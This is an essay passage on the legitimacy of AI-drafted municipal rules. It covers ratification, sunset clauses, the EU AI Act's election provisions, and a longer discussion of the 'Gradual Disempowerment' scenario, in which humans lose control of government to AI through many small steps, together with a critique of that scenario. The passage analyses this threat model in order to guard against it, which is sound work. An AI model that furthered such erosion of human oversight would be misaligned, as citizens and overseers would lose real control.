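Philosophers disagree about how much opacity matters in itself. John Danaher has argued that rule by algorithm is illegitimate because people cannot follow its decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to further wrongs, such as breaches of a government's duties to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Critics would then need another reason to call rule by algorithm illegitimate. Even if this reply works for a government made up entirely of algorithms, it does not help a council that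 enacts an AI's proposal, because council members owe residents reasons. A prediction that residents would like a policy does not explain why a cleaner should pay as much as a banker.

### Ratification, appeal, revision and repeal

*Ratification* is the decision by people or their representatives that puts a proposed rule into force. In Democratic AI, four players and a weighted lottery decided which referee would run four more rounds. The rule ended automatically after those rounds, whereas a law usually stays in force until someone repeals it.

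A council has to be clear about what it is ratifying. If it adopts a system that resets tolls every month, rather than a fixed list, it gives that system the power to make law without knowing what the tolls will be. Sætra describes AI policies that would continuously experiment and respond to changes in people's preferences and behaviour. Under such a system, a toll of two euros that rose by 3% a month would pass four euros within two years, although no single increase would have seemed worth a debate. The council could prevent this by setting a maximum and requiring a new vote before the system exceeds it.

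Residents need two kinds of appeal. A driver charged for somebody else's car needs an official who can cancel the bill. A driver who thinks the rule itself is unfair to her needs a court or elected body that can suspend or change it. Sætra's supervisory council might hear both kinds of complaint, but without its own technical staff it would end up asking the system's makers whether the system was at fault.

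Repeal has to be possible in practice as well as in law. A *sunset clause* makes a rule lapse on a fixed date unless the council renews it, so supporters have to persuade the council again. The clause helps only if the city can still run its roads the day after the rule lapses. The city would need to keep a simple fallback charge ready, own its traffic data and employ at least a few people who could set tolls by hand. These preparations cost money every year and look wasteful until the city needs them.

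### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. This category excludes tools whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them.

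The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the listed uses, including those meant to influence voting.

Even then, the Act will cover only part of the process. A chatbot that a city builds to win a referendum on its congestion charge clearly fits the description. One intended only to explain the charge may not, although an explanation can also change votes. A system that searches for the charge most likely to win probably falls outside the description because residents never interact with it, and drafting legislation is not on the list.

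The Act also has a disclosure rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Even if the rule covers by-laws, which is doubtful, a council that had read the draft would be exempt. In Porto Alegre, council member Ramiro Rosário did not tell his colleagues that a chatbot had written his bill, and the Act has no specific rule that would require a council member to do so.

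Council members would learn more from a short statement of the objective, the rival policies considered, the people consulted and the groups expected to lose out than from a label saying "drafted with AI". The label would not help them much because it would soon appear on nearly everything.

### Losing control by degrees

All these safeguards assume that people can still enforce them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose this power through many small steps, without any AI system trying to seize it.

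Kulveit and colleagues think governments serve their citizens partly because citizens can vote and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and the wider population can stop cooperating. If AI comes to do most of this work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less to fear from unhappy citizens. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on the people they govern. Its citizens would be like head players in the Democratic AI game whose coins the fund no longer needed.

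Elections might continue, and politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. In a more extreme version, AI systems would write laws too complex for anyone to follow without AI. A review board might formally oversee the systems but need other AI systems to understand what it was reviewing.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A country that kept people involved in every decision might fall behind rivals that did not. Companies that profited from AI could spend the money lobbying for fewer limits, which would bring them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues also think that some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

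Their own proposals include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, a requirement that people can understand what AI systems produce, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They also do not assume that more voting would help, since a direct democracy might be more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes.

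Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the ways people organise, resist and change direction. How people respond to AI depends on what they believe about it. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and can bring it down, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička therefore expects more reversals and sudden breaks than a steady decline would involve.

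The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they use the example of taxing AI companies to show how it can backfire. But they do not estimate how strong it would be, and people have fought hard over changes as small as a nine-dollar toll. Jedlička, however, shows only that conflict is likely, not that resistance would succeed. People resist a toll because they can see it and know whom to blame, which is not true of a slow change in who drafts the options.

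The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily, so it does not show what happens when a government stops needing its citizens. The scenario as a whole remains a forecast based on plausible mechanisms, and no one has yet measured how far any government has moved toward it.

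Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, the complexity of legislation and the part AI plays in forming policy. A city could also test its dependence directly by having officials set the tolls without the system for one month a year, using only the staff and records they have. If the council could not get through the month, it would learn that its vote to approve the tolls gave it little real control over them.
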